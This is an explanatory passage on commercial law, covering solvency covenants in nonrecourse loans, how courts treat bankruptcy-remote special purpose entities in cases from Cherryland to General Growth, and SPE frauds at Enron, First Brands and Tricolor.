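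The judges acknowledged that their reading seemed to conflict with the usual idea of nonrecourse debt. Other parties had warned them of an economic disaster for Michigan businesses. The judges replied that it was not their job to save litigants from bad bargains, and that public policy was a matter for the legislature.

### Gratiot: one missed payment

Fifteen days earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan had reached a similar result in *51382 Gratiot Avenue Holdings, LLC v. Chesterfield Development Company, LLC*, where much more money was at stake. Chesterfield had borrowed $17 million from a Morgan Stanley company in 2005 against a shopping centre. In December 2009 it stopped making its monthly payments of $103,483. Gratiot, which had acquired the loan, bought the centre at auction for $7.6 million, then claimed a shortfall of $12.24 million from Chesterfield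 and its guarantor, John Damico.

Under the covenant, Chesterfield could not "become insolvent" or "fail to pay its debts and liabilities from its assets" as they fell due. Doing either made the loan fully recourse.

The defendants argued that a nonrecourse debt could never make the borrower insolvent, because the debt could never be larger than the value of the building unless something else had already triggered recourse. Judge Robert Cleland thought this argument had some merit, but it didn't help them with the second part of the covenant, because Chesterfield had promised to pay the whole loan and had stopped paying. He rejected their arguments that a company with no assets left can't fail to pay "from its assets" and that missing one debt is not a failure to pay "debts".

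Their better objection was that if a missed mortgage payment was enough to make the loan recourse, the promise of a nonrecourse loan seemed to mean nothing. Cleland answered that the promise would still apply to some defaults, such as a borrower's failure to insure a building worth more than the loan. That gives the promise some meaning, but it is still nearly useless, because when the building is worth more than the loan, there will often be no shortfall to protect the owner from.

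Cleland also accepted that the wording might be broad enough to cover a late utility bill. A mortgage broker swore that a Morgan Stanley loan officer had told him explicitly that nobody would be personally liable for non-payment. Cleland would not use this testimony to change the meaning of clear wording. He thought it showed, at most, that both sides had misunderstood the legal effect of what they signed, and both were sophisticated parties with lawyers.

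The rulings surprised many lawyers. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, guaranties like these were usually thought to take effect only if the guarantor did something wrongful. Alston & Bird (2012) wrote that the rulings left borrowers and guarantors with very different liabilities from those they thought they had documented.

The judges' decision is defensible. Loans are often sold, and a later buyer can read the contract but can't know what a broker and a loan officer said to each other years before. Neither Wells Fargo nor Gratiot had made the original loan. If courts corrected clear terms whenever one side could show that the industry expected something else, the terms would be less useful to everyone who relied on them. Still, the original parties to the Gratiot loan may well have agreed to something different from what the contract said, and the lawyers who checked the documents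 before closing didn't prevent the mismatch.

### The statute and the appeals

Michigan's legislature responded within about three months with the Nonrecourse Mortgage Loan Act, which took effect on March 29, 2012. The act bars lenders from using a borrower's promise to stay solvent as grounds for treating a nonrecourse loan as recourse or for suing the borrower or guarantor. It applies to existing loans as well as new ones.

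At a Senate hearing, a mortgage banker had testified that more than half of his firm's $2.8 billion of nonrecourse loans might count as insolvent. Developers said they would struggle to borrow again if they had to list these unexpected liabilities. Nobody estimated how many loans in the state had the troublesome wording. Wells Fargo called the warnings exaggerated and pointed out that Robert Schostak, David's brother, was chairman of the state Republican Party. Robert denied pushing for the law, Legal News (2013) reported. The House passed the bill 97 to 12, and five of 38 senators opposed it.

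The Cherryland case was still on appeal, and the Michigan Supreme Court sent it back to the Court of Appeals to reconsider under the Act. In April 2013 that court reversed the result. Schostak's guaranty contained sweeping waivers, including of future defences and statutory rights, but the court held that these could not keep him liable in spite of the Act.

Wells Fargo argued that the Act violated the constitutional ban on laws that impair contracts. Modern courts balance the harm to the contract against the law's public purpose. The judges doubted that Wells Fargo should have expected the loan to stay nonrecourse when the documents clearly said otherwise, but they didn't decide whether the Act substantially impaired the contract. They held that any impairment was justified because the legislature had a legitimate economic purpose and had chosen a reasonable way to pursue it. They also rejected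 arguments based on due process and the separation of powers.

Wells Fargo then got the trial court's permission to pursue other grounds for relief. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Wells Fargo Bank Na v. Cherryland Mall Ltd Partnership* (2014) paused the trial proceedings and required the Court of Appeals to decide whether the trial court had the power to grant that permission.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a more extreme claim in 2015 in *Borman, LLC v. 18718 Borman, LLC*. A buyer had paid $756,000 for a Detroit property at auction and then sued the borrower and its guarantor for a shortfall of roughly $6 million. The district court upheld the Act and ruled for the borrower, and the Sixth Circuit affirmed. But the Act is a Michigan law, and Weltman's *Liability in a Non-Recourse Loan*, a law firm's note from the time of the Cherryland appeal, warns that it did not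 protect borrowers in other states.

### Precise words, badly aimed

The solvency covenants were easy enough to apply, but they made an owner liable for an outcome he only partly controlled. The threat of a $2.1 million bill would give Schostak a good reason not to put the partnership into bankruptcy, but he couldn't control what a mall would be worth after a recession. He could perhaps have kept the partnership solvent by putting in more of his own money, but a nonrecourse loan is supposed to spare the owner from having to do that.

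Listing the terms in detail did not solve this. The Gratiot note excluded three of its single-purpose covenants from the full-recourse penalty, so somebody had presumably gone through them one by one. But breaking the solvency promise still triggered the penalty. Either the lender wanted that, or nobody thought through what would happen when a tenant left and the rent ran short.

The Michigan Act dealt with the problem by separating solvency from conduct. It covers terms that relate solely to the borrower's solvency, so lenders can still penalize an owner who breaks a promise not to file for bankruptcy. The 2013 ruling also left in place a claim Wells Fargo had won against Schostak for $61,958 of misapplied rents, about a thirty-fifth of what he would have owed for the partnership's insolvency.

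## Do the limits hold when the parent company fails?

A recourse guaranty is worth little when the sponsor that signed it has failed too. The SPE's lenders then depend on the SPE's legal structure. They need a judge to accept that its assets belong to it alone, and that it should stay out of bankruptcy while its sponsor goes through it. American judges have mostly accepted that the assets are separate, but they have often let the SPE file for bankruptcy.

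### Whose assets are they?

LTV Steel, a large American steelmaker, had sold its customers' unpaid bills to one SPE and its inventory to another, and both SPEs had borrowed against what they bought. LTV filed for bankruptcy at the end of 2000. Neither SPE was in bankruptcy at the time, but LTV asked the judge to let it spend the cash coming in from their assets because it had little other money to run its mills. The judge agreed in an interim order. Abbey National, a British bank that had financed the unpaid bills, asked the judge to change the order, arguing that LTV had sold the bills and no longer had any right to them.

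In 2001 the judge let the interim order stand. He held that LTV seemed to have kept at least some interest in the assets, since it had bought the raw materials, worked on them and sold the finished steel. He also took into account that cutting off the cash would probably have closed the company and put thousands of people out of work. He didn't decide whether the sales were really loans, which he thought would take more evidence. The parties settled before anyone ruled on that question, and LTV accepted in the settlement that the sales were true sales.

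So the case is weak authority on what counts as a true sale. Investors were alarmed that a judge could let a bankrupt sponsor spend the cash before deciding who owned it.

This was the ruling behind Ayotte and Gaon's finding, cited by Schwarcz, that bankruptcy remoteness lowers borrowing costs. Investors charged more after a judge put the protection in doubt, so they must have been charging less because they thought they had it. This evidence is more persuasive than an estimate from a model because it rests on what investors did. But it only shows the effect of doubt raised by one unfinished case, and losing the protection altogether would presumably raise borrowing costs further.

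A court may also ask whether the SPE really bought the assets. Doctors Hospital of Hyde Park, in Chicago, had transferred its receivables (unpaid bills owed to it) to an SPE that had no office, telephone number, checking account or stationery of its own. In 2010 a federal appeals court thought this might mean that the hospital had never really sold the receivables, and sent the case back to the bankruptcy court. Ramos Muñoz considers the resulting 2013 decision perhaps the greatest effort by a judge to find a legal meaning in the commercial term "bankruptcy-remote". In it, Judge Schmetterer described a structure that holds a defined group of assets and protects them from being administered in a bankruptcy. He found that the hospital's SPE had been separate enough, and the lender's side won, six years after the first trial ruling. Much of the dispute would have been avoided if the SPE had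 had its own checking account and stationery.

### Owens Corning and the test for pooling

Owens Corning, a maker of building materials, went bankrupt in 2000 because of asbestos claims. Its banks had guaranties from its subsidiaries, so they could claim against each subsidiary as well as the parent. A proposed reorganization plan treated the whole group as one company, which is called substantive consolidation. That would have made the guaranties worthless and left more for the other creditors. The trial judge approved the consolidation, but in 2005 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, reversed the decision.

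Under the Third Circuit's test, anyone who wants to pool companies over a creditor's objection has to prove one of two things:

- Before the bankruptcy, the companies ignored their separateness so thoroughly that creditors relied on this and dealt with them as one.
- Since the bankruptcy, their assets and debts have been so scrambled that the cost of separating them would hurt all creditors.

McDonald and colleagues point out that "all creditors" means every creditor must recover less if the companies stay separate. Making the case quicker or simpler isn't enough to justify combining them. Owens Corning's banks had bargained for guaranties from particular subsidiaries, which would have been pointless if they thought they were lending to a single company.

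These subsidiaries were ordinary operating businesses. An SPE that has kept its own accounts and corrected people who mistook it for its sponsor should be even harder to consolidate. Consolidation can greatly change how much creditors recover. In a 2017 Delaware case about a grocery chain, creditors of the holding company argued that it would cut their recovery from 100% to 21% and raise the recovery of the operating companies' creditors from nothing to 20%.

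The strict test doesn't apply everywhere. McDonald and colleagues explain that the Second Circuit, which covers New York, also allows consolidation only if it effectively harms no creditor. Appeals courts for the District of Columbia, the Southeast and the West Coast ask instead whether the benefits heavily outweigh the harm. Taken literally, that test should be almost impossible to meet, because one creditor usually gains at another's expense. In practice, judges using it declare that the benefits are greater without calculating the benefits or the harm.

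The law professor Douglas Baird, whom McDonald and colleagues cite, suspects that judges who think a reorganization depends on consolidation tend to find that whatever test applies allows it. However, the US Supreme Court has been limiting the powers that bankruptcy judges claim without clear support in the statute, and substantive consolidation does not appear in the Bankruptcy Code. The strict test seems to fit the Court's current approach better, but the Court has not yet chosen between the two tests.

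### Kingston Square: the owner finds some creditors

An SPE can end up in bankruptcy even when its assets are kept separate. In *In re Kingston Square Associates*, Judge Brozman (1997) considered eleven property companies whose charters seemed to prevent a bankruptcy filing without the lender's consent.

Morton Ginsberg controlled thirty-eight entities that owned apartment complexes. In 1991 and 1993 the entities borrowed about $277 million in two deals arranged by the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette (DLJ). DLJ turned the mortgages into securities and later bought all the securities back. The entities couldn't file for bankruptcy unless every director agreed. The boards consisted of Ginsberg, a colleague he had chosen, and an independent director, Laurence Richardson. Richardson had been a vice president at DLJ and a consultant on the first deal. He received $25,000 a year for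 sitting on these boards and another $30,000 for serving on others at DLJ's request.

By the middle of 1996 the lenders had judgments for roughly $370 million and were foreclosing on all thirty-eight properties. Ginsberg had an appraisal that valued them at $884 million, so he believed foreclosure would destroy a great deal of value. He didn't ask the boards to approve a bankruptcy, because he was sure Richardson would never vote for one. Instead, one of his companies paid a law firm $75,000 to find creditors who would force the borrowers into bankruptcy. The firm wrote to suppliers and promised joining would cost them nothing. Only two suppliers agreed, and the other five petitioners were professionals who had worked for the properties, including three law firms and an appraiser. The petitions against three Florida companies arrived the day before their foreclosure sales.

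Brozman had no doubt that Ginsberg had orchestrated the filings. The lenders argued that this was collusion and required dismissal. They relied on an earlier case in which a woman's stepfather filed against her after a court had barred her from filing for a year. Brozman thought that case was different because the stepfather had helped to evade a court order, whereas Ginsberg had only got round a bylaw, which restricted the companies but not their creditors. She also saw some reason to think that the companies could reorganize, so she refused to dismiss the cases.

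The case reflected badly on Richardson. The boards had held no meetings between the closing of the loans and December 1996, when Brozman strongly suggested one. Richardson knew by 1995 that the lenders were foreclosing and had asked nobody about it, although he had pressed DLJ for his fees when they were late. At the meeting he abstained, which had the effect of a veto, and he then took five weeks to send eleven pages of questions. Brozman called this a "transparent stalling tactic". She ordered that trustees be appointed to run the companies because the boards seemed to have abandoned their duties.

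According to *Debtor may avoid bankruptcy remote provisions by orchestrating filing of involuntary bankruptcy*, a summary by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, the ruling applies only where the property may be worth more than the debt, so not every borrower can do the same. A promise not to petition for the company's bankruptcy, signed by each supplier and adviser when hired, might also have blocked Ginsberg's route.

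An SPE's own investors may also want to put it into bankruptcy. In *In re Zais Inv. Grade Ltd. VII* (2011), senior noteholders filed a bankruptcy petition against the company that issued their notes. The junior noteholders objected because a quick sale of the assets might repay the senior notes and leave nothing for the junior ones. Judge Lyons let the case go ahead.

### General Growth Properties: 388 companies at once

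General Growth Properties owned or managed more than 200 shopping centres, many of them through separate SPEs. The properties' operating income rose 4.5% in 2008, to $2.59 billion, and the group reported assets of $29.6 billion and liabilities of $27.3 billion.

But General Growth's mortgages typically ran for three to seven years and repaid little principal until a large final payment, so the group constantly had to take out new loans to repay old ones. Then the market for commercial mortgage-backed securities collapsed, with issuance in the last quarter of 2008 down 98% from a year earlier. General Growth had about $18.4 billion of debt that had come due or would by the end of 2012. In April 2009 it put 388 of its companies into Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law for reorganizing a business.

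Lenders to about twenty of these companies, which together owed $1.83 billion, asked the court to dismiss the companies' bankruptcy cases. The lenders argued that none of these companies had a mortgage maturing before March 2010, and that a solvent SPE should not file for bankruptcy just because its parent was in trouble. Judge Gropper (2009) refused to dismiss the cases in *In re General Growth Properties, Inc*.

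Since a voluntary filing requires no particular degree of distress, Gropper declined to set a rule that a company must wait to file until its main debt is one, two or three years from maturity. The companies also had problems of their own. Four had loans that were in default, or would have been, because of events at their affiliates. The company that owned a mall in Tucson had failed to refinance on schedule, and the interest rate on its loan had jumped from 5% to 9.26%. The boards had discussed the decision at seven meetings, looked at each company separately, and left fourteen out of the filing.

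The lenders also complained that nobody had tried to negotiate with them first, but this was partly because of their own structure. Securitization trusts held many of the mortgages, and the master servicers who ran those trusts day to day had no power to change a loan's main terms. Only a special servicer could do that, and special servicers took over only when a loan was in or near default. General Growth tried to arrange a meeting of special servicers in February 2009 but cancelled it because only one was willing to come.

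Gropper's more important holding was that the companies could consider the interests of the whole group. He accepted that the lenders had set up the SPEs to insulate each mall from its affiliates. But the lenders had also made loans that would need refinancing within a few years, and they knew that the borrower belonged to a much larger group that might have to help. If the group lost its ability to borrow, each mall was bound to suffer. The parent companies had billions of dollars of unsecured debt, and Gropper didn't see how they could restructure it responsibly while the malls that supplied their cash had no known way to repay their own loans.

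### The managers nobody told

Some of these SPEs needed the consent of two independent managers before they could file for bankruptcy. Corporation Service Company had supplied at least two people who between them sat on the boards of more than 150 General Growth companies. No evidence suggested that they knew anything about real estate.

Before the filing, General Growth replaced the managers with Charles Cremens and John Howard, whom it described as "seasoned individuals". It said it wanted people who understood restructuring and had time to study the properties. It didn't tell the old managers at the time. Their dismissal letter was dated April 16, the day of the main filing, and gave March 4 as the date their service had ended. General Growth's president testified that earlier notice might have led to publicity about the company's plans, and that no contract required it to give any.

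Gropper called the firing "admittedly surreptitious" but didn't find enough bad faith in it to dismiss the cases. The SPEs' documents didn't forbid the firing, the new managers met the definition of independence, and the fired managers conceded that General Growth had followed the documents.

In his view, the lenders' deeper mistake was misunderstanding the independent manager's role. An officer at one of the firms acting for them testified that he had expected the independent board member to prevent a bankruptcy filing. The operating agreements gave this some support, since they required the managers to consider "only the interests of the Company, including its respective creditors". But that requirement applied only as far as the law permitted, and the same agreements gave the managers duties like those of a director of a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware law, directors of a solvent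 corporation owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, and the shareholder here was General Growth.

To show that the filing was premature, the lenders had to argue that the SPEs were healthy. That undercut their claim that the managers had a duty to put lenders first, because the managers had no such duty if the SPEs were healthy. An insolvent SPE would have been a harder case, because Delaware lets creditors of an insolvent corporation sue on its behalf when directors breach their duties.

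McDonald and colleagues are more critical. They write that the replacement managers were friendly to the parent and willing to vote for bankruptcy, and that the filing was plainly a way to reach the profitable malls' cash. This fairly describes what the group needed. But the two dismissed managers still sat on some of the boards and voted for bankruptcy there too, so keeping them on the other boards might have changed nothing.

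### What the lenders kept

In May 2009 Gropper let General Growth use the malls' surplus income at the parent level, over the objections of many lenders who thought this violated the companies' separateness. In return, the lenders received interest at the ordinary rate, continued upkeep of the malls, a claim on the money moved up to the parent, and a second-ranking claim on certain other properties. The firm that lent General Growth new money for the bankruptcy got no claim on the malls that might harm the existing mortgages.

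The lenders stopped receiving repayments of principal. MetLife, an insurer, also stopped receiving interest on a loan secured only by an ownership stake rather than a building. Gropper regarded this as an inconvenience that did not justify dismissing a bankruptcy. He added that his opinion did not imply that a court could properly consolidate any of these companies with another. Each mall's debts stayed separate from the others', and its lender kept first claim on the building.

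Despite that distinction, Law Journal Newsletters (2009) warned the following month that creditors shouldn't assume an independent manager will keep a solvent SPE out of its parent's bankruptcy.

### Rewriting the agreement

Drafters responded to the secret dismissals by requiring cause and notice for removing an independent manager. Rating agencies and many investors also began to insist on professional independent managers. McDonald and colleagues say these managers understand that their role is not to block a bankruptcy, which is nearly the opposite of what the General Growth lenders had wanted.

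The clause that most directly addresses Gropper's ruling bars the manager from considering the sponsor's other businesses. If General Growth's agreements had included this clause, a manager would have had to justify each mall's bankruptcy filing by how it benefited that mall.

The clause probably makes it harder for the manager to file for the group's convenience, but a private agreement can't control how a court decides whether a filing was in good faith. Judge Gropper considered the group's interests when he decided that question. A manager could also honestly conclude that a mall with a large loan to refinance was safer in bankruptcy alongside its parent than outside it.

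A judge can dismiss an SPE's bankruptcy filing even when its independent directors have approved it. In 2021 GVS Portfolio I B, an SPE near the top of a chain of companies that owned self-storage facilities, filed for bankruptcy when its lender was about to foreclose. Its two independent directors had each hired a lawyer, reviewed the matter and approved the filing. McDonald and colleagues recount that a Delaware judge dismissed it. The SPE had one asset, pledged to one lender, and the two were already in litigation over it in a New York court. The judge concluded that the SPE had filed to gain an advantage in that litigation.

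This is compatible with General Growth, where hundreds of companies had billions of dollars of debt to reorganize. McDonald and colleagues think securitization lenders could use the same argument as the GVS lender, because an SPE that has pledged everything it owns has nothing left to reorganize with. If so, the rule against bad-faith filings may sometimes protect a lender better than the independent director.

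### Vetoes for lenders and investors

Two 2016 rulings show why judges refuse to enforce a golden share or similar veto held by a lender. In one, Intervention Energy, an oil and gas company, had given its lender a single unit of ownership and the right to approve any bankruptcy. A Delaware judge held that the lender was an owner in name only, and that enforcing its veto would let a creditor use a contract to keep its borrower from filing for bankruptcy, which federal public policy forbids.

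The lender to Lake Michigan Beach Pottawattamie Resort had become a "special member" of the company with a similar veto over bankruptcy filings. The agreement said that the lender could consider only its own interests and had no duty to the company. The judge in Illinois thought the veto was invalid for this reason, because anyone with the power to block a bankruptcy must have a director's normal duties, and so must sometimes vote for a filing that the lender would oppose.

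An investor with real money at stake was able to enforce its veto over a bankruptcy filing. Franchise Services of North America, a car rental business, had sold the investor $15 million of preferred shares and needed its consent to file for bankruptcy, but filed without asking. In 2018 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal of the bankruptcy case. The court found nothing in Delaware law against giving a shareholder this veto. It said a minority shareholder may vote in its own interest unless it actually controls the company, and control takes much more than one veto. Even if the investor had breached a duty, the remedy would have been to sue it, not to ignore its vote. The investor's parent company was also owed fees, but the court still considered the investor a genuine shareholder rather than a lender in disguise.

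Judge Mary Walrath in Delaware has been less accommodating. In the Pace Industries case of 2020, she overrode a veto held by a genuine shareholder. She found that, in the circumstances, the veto gave its holder a duty to consider everybody's interests, and the holder hadn't suggested any workable alternative to bankruptcy. In a case she considered in 2021, the owner of 245 Park Avenue, a Manhattan office tower, had filed for bankruptcy without the consent of its investor, SL Green, which had a contractual say over any filing. The owner filed the day before a deadline that would have let SL Green demand its money back and force a sale. Walrath let the case continue. She thought SL Green's investment was "more akin to debt than equity" because it came with a fixed return, no share of the profits and a right to foreclose.

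Neither of Walrath's rulings binds other courts, so a Texas court may enforce a veto that a Delaware court would reject. Judges seem to most dislike vetoes whose holders would never have a reason to consent. Requiring an independent manager's consent is easier to defend because the manager is supposed to be capable of giving it.

### Separate assets and the bar on filing

Suppose the developer behind Dock Road, the warehouse company, goes bankrupt and puts Dock Road into bankruptcy too, with the independent manager's consent. If the judge follows General Growth, the bank can't foreclose for now. The bank still receives its $780,000 of interest a year, but the developer may use the $520,000 of spare rent to keep operating, and the bank has a claim to get that money back. The developer's creditors still can't be paid from the $20 million warehouse until Dock Road has paid the $13 million it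 owes.

The separation of assets has held up better than the bar on filing, partly because a judge can check whether it exists. By the time of a bankruptcy, Dock Road either has its own bank account, books and invoices or it doesn't. The bank has also already lent money on the strength of them, so a judge who ignored them would be using the bank's money to pay the developer's creditors.

A bar on filing requires a judge to enforce a decision that the parties made years earlier, before anyone knew why the company might need bankruptcy. It also depends on what a particular person decides when the company is considering whether to file. The sponsor may be able to replace that person, as General Growth did, or find creditors to file instead, as Ginsberg did. A manager who takes the job seriously may also look at the figures and agree that the company should file.

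## How have special purpose entities been misused?

In the worst SPE scandals, the entities had narrow purposes and the usual covenants, but something that everyone took for granted was false. Enron's entities were supposed to be independent of Enron. Lenders to First Brands thought they were lending against invoices and inventory that nobody else had a claim to. Other SPEs have caused losses for outsiders without deceiving anyone who signed the documents.

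### Enron's independent partners

Enron, a Texas energy company, used SPEs to keep debts and losses out of its accounts before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. The accounting rules of the time let a company leave an SPE out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the SPE and had money at risk equal to at least 3% of the SPE's assets. *Report of the Special Investigation Committee* (Powers, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board, describes how Enron got around both conditions.

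Enron set up Chewco in 1997 to buy a pension fund's share of a joint venture for $383 million. The venture's debts had stayed out of Enron's accounts because the pension fund was independent of Enron, and they could stay out only if Chewco was independent too. Chewco therefore needed about $11.5 million in equity from independent investors. Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who ran Chewco, put up $125,000 with his partner. Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million through loans presented as equity, but it insisted on $6.6 million in cash as security, so less than half of the required money was at risk.

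In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts to include Chewco and the joint venture. This cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $405 million, or about 15%, and added $628 million to its debt for 2000. By the time of the correction, Kopper and his partner had received more than $10 million on their $125,000 investment.

Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron. The board knew about his role and waived its conflict-of-interest rules to allow it. Better terms for Enron in these deals meant less money for Fastow, yet Salon (2002) reports that the Powers inquiry found at least 13 deals in which the people negotiating for Enron against LJM2 worked directly or indirectly under him.

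Fastow made $30 million from the partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). In one deal, Fastow invested $25,000, and about two months later a Fastow family foundation received $4.5 million. Two other employees each invested about $5,800 and received about $1 million. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reports that Fastow had told the board he would get nothing from the Enron stock involved.

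The deals made little sense except as accounting. Late in 1999 Enron sold seven assets to the LJM partnerships, then bought five of them back after the reporting period had closed. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when an asset seemed to have fallen in value and a real buyer would have lost money.

Enron also paid for protection against losses on its investments from SPEs called the Raptors. The Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock, so they could pay only while Enron's share price held up. Powers concluded that these deals had inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year.

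Andersen, Enron's auditor, called the report self-serving because Enron's board had picked its authors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. That is a fair reason to be cautious about how the report divides blame between the board, the managers and Andersen. It doesn't cast much doubt on the basic facts, because Enron had corrected its Chewco figures before the report came out, and Kopper and Fastow later pleaded guilty to federal crimes.

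In an ordinary securitization, noteholders lose money if the SPE turns out not to be separate from its sponsor, so they have a reason to check. LJM2's investors were making money because it was not separate from Enron. Enron's shareholders and lenders stood to lose, and they never saw the documents. The board and the auditor saw some of them but depended on Enron's managers for much of what they knew.

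One of Enron's subsidiaries was properly separate. When Enron bought Portland General Electric in 1997, Oregon's utility regulator required it, as a condition of the purchase, to keep the company in a bankruptcy-remote structure. Schwarcz, who calls this kind of protection ring-fencing, recounts that Portland General stayed out of bankruptcy when Enron went in. It probably helped that an outside regulator had imposed the limits to protect customers, whereas Enron's own finance staff had designed Chewco and LJM to improve its accounts.

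Other companies besides Enron used SPEs this way. PNC, an American bank, agreed in 2003 to pay $90 million in restitution and $25 million in penalties over its improper use of them. Two years later, the SEC's staff studied the filings of 200 companies and recommended discouraging deals made mainly for accounting reasons. The staff still approved of securitizations that raised money more cheaply or managed a real risk.

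### Sponsors who paid without having to

Enron's ties to its SPEs were secretly too close. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, investors often hoped that sponsors had close ties to their SPEs. Buyers of credit-card securities expected sponsors to support the securities. Gorton and Souleles explain this support as part of an agreement that cannot be put in writing.

A written promise to cover losses would undermine the true sale and might bring the SPE's debt back into the sponsor's accounts. But a sponsor has a reason to cover losses even without one, because if it abandons one SPE, investors may not buy notes from the next. If a rescue would cost a card lender $200 million and future securitizations would save it $500 million, the lender will probably pay. A lender that is about to collapse has no future savings to protect, so the unwritten promise is weakest when investors most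 need it.

In 2007, some special purpose entities (SPEs) held long-term assets such as mortgage loans, which they had funded by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that often comes due within 30 days. An SPE that earned 5.5% on $10 billion of assets and paid 5.2% on its paper would make $30 million a year as long as investors kept buying new paper. If they stopped for a month, it would owe up to $10 billion in cash that it didn't have.

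When investors stopped funding the SPEs, major banks paid or took over hundreds of billions of dollars of their SPEs' debts to protect their own reputations, according to Schwarcz. HSBC alone absorbed $45 billion of assets. The rescues helped the SPEs' investors, but the banks took back risks that their balance sheets had not shown. A large enough rescue can weaken a bank and frighten those who deal with it.

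Not all of this support was voluntary. In *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013), the economists Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez found that banks had mostly given explicit guarantees to the conduits they sponsored. Conduits were the most common kind of commercial-paper SPE and held $1.3 trillion of assets. The banks worded the guarantees as help with short-term cash, so they had to hold much less capital than if the assets had been on their own books. In practice the guarantees also covered most credit losses, so outside investors lost little.

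Because these guarantees were written down, the conduits are a weaker example of unwritten support than people sometimes suggest. They are more worrying in one respect, because regulators could have read the guarantees, yet allowed the banks to hold little capital against them. Structured investment vehicles, a related kind of SPE, were clearer cases of voluntary rescue, since their sponsors had usually promised much less.

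Schwarcz suggests requiring these SPEs to arrange backup funding in advance. Banks typically charge 0.05% to 0.15% a year for it, or $5 million to $15 million on $10 billion of paper. The fee is low because the bank doesn't have to buy paper from an insolvent SPE. The funding would therefore help a sound SPE through a temporary cash shortage, but wouldn't save one whose mortgages had gone bad. In 2007, investors couldn't tell which SPEs held the bad mortgages.

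### Assets that were missing or pledged twice

First Brands sold car parts, including FRAM filters and Autolite spark plugs, under more than 25 brands and had about $5 billion in annual sales. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2025, the same month as Tricolor, a Texas company that sold and financed used cars.

National Law Review's *First Brands After Conversion* lists about $6.1 billion of ordinary debt on First Brands' balance sheet and $2.3 billion borrowed through SPEs. The company raised another $2.3 billion through factoring (selling customers' unpaid invoices for immediate cash) and about $800 million through financing for purchases from suppliers. These categories could overlap, and no single document reconciled them. First Brands had $12 million in its corporate bank accounts when it failed, according to CBS News' *First Brands founder Patrick James and brother Edward indicted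 on fraud charges*.

In a complaint reported by ION Analytics, First Brands, under new management, accused its founder, Patrick James, of raising at least $2.3 billion on invoices that didn't exist and another $2.3 billion by using SPEs to pledge the same collateral twice. Federal prosecutors allege much the same. Plant Services' *First Brands Holdings’ collapse to bankruptcy and Ponzi scheme closes manufacturing businesses* (2026) summarizes their allegation that entities that were separate in name only borrowed money to buy First Brands' inventory, then pledged that inventory for more loans.

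Double pledging can go on for years without the lenders noticing. Suppose an SPE borrows $80 million against $100 million of brake pads, and its sponsor borrows another $80 million from another lender against the same pads. Both lenders receive their interest, and either could count the pads in the warehouse and find them all there. They learn about each other only when the sponsor fails, leaving $100 million of pads to cover $160 million of debt.

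Martin De Luca, an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, filed an interim report in April 2026. He found evidence of "widespread fraud" against the firms that bought First Brands' invoices, according to Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud*. First Brands sent these firms spreadsheets of false data, and they typically never saw the invoices. First Brands also collected the customers' payments itself, so it could repay a firm with money from new factoring deals and the firm would think the customers had paid.

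The contracts were supposed to prevent this. Octus describes an agreement with the finance company Raistone that required First Brands to hold the money it collected in trust, apart from its own property. That promise closely resembles a separateness covenant and had the same weakness, because Raistone relied on First Brands to monitor its own compliance.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Report Details First Brands Accounting, Audits* (2026), the court-appointed examiner, De Luca, reported that First Brands chose its auditor so that it could "do what we want", though he wanted to investigate the auditor's work further. Truck Parts and Service's *Court-appointed examiner reveals findings in First Brands bankruptcy* reports that he also identified 36 transfers, totaling $720 million, to the company's founder, James, or to companies James controlled. James replied that the transfers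 appeared in First Brands' ledger and that about $600 million had gone back to accounts the company could use. De Luca had spent his $7 million budget before he could finish investigating, so neither version is complete.

Prosecutors indicted James and his brother Edward in January 2026, and both pleaded not guilty. Finance News Network reported that the judge set a trial for July 13, but National Law Review still described the charges as allegations in September. Two other executives had pleaded guilty by then and were cooperating with prosecutors. Their pleas make it very likely that there was a fraud but don't prove what the James brothers did.

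The bankruptcy court hasn't decided who was to blame either. In August 2026 Judge Christopher Lopez rejected First Brands' plan to pay its creditors. The plan needed $1.9 billion to $2 billion from future lawsuits to cover the claims that had to be paid first. On September 1 he moved the remaining cases to Chapter 7, the part of US bankruptcy law for winding up a company. At that point First Brands still owed at least $222 million in debts it had run up during the bankruptcy.

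Tricolor is a harder case for defenders of SPEs because it sold securities backed by car loans, much like the simple trust in the first section. The SEC (2026) alleges that Tricolor raised more than $1.9 billion from these securities between 2020 and its failure. The agency says Tricolor told investors that nobody else had a claim on the loans, when it had already pledged many elsewhere or soon would. Tricolor also allegedly altered records so that loans in default looked current and could go into the pools. Investors were still owed more than $945 million of principal when the company failed.

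These too are mostly allegations, although Tricolor's former chief operating officer has pleaded guilty (Law360, *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*). In August 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the most serious charge against the founder, Daniel Chu (Berg, 2026, *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*). The ruling allows the charge to go to trial but doesn't decide whether he is guilty.

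The usual legal opinions couldn't have caught either fraud, because a true-sale opinion addresses whether a transfer counts as a sale and assumes that the assets exist. Texas law normally treats a transfer of invoices as a sale if the parties call it one, except in cases of fraud. When invoices may be fake, judges have to work out which ones existed, who owned them and where the money went.

A trust with no staff is especially exposed to this kind of fraud. Its narrow role keeps it from making bad decisions of its own, but also leaves it with nobody who might recognize a borrower's name. All its information comes from the sponsor and the servicer, which are often the same firm.

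Routine checks should have caught these problems. A lender could have asked First Brands' customers whether they owed the money, or had them pay into an account that First Brands couldn't access. For car loans, each vehicle has a unique identification number, so lenders could have compared their lists to find any car that appeared twice. National Law Review recommends such matching across all of a borrower's lenders, along with direct access to the borrower's accounting system and bank data.

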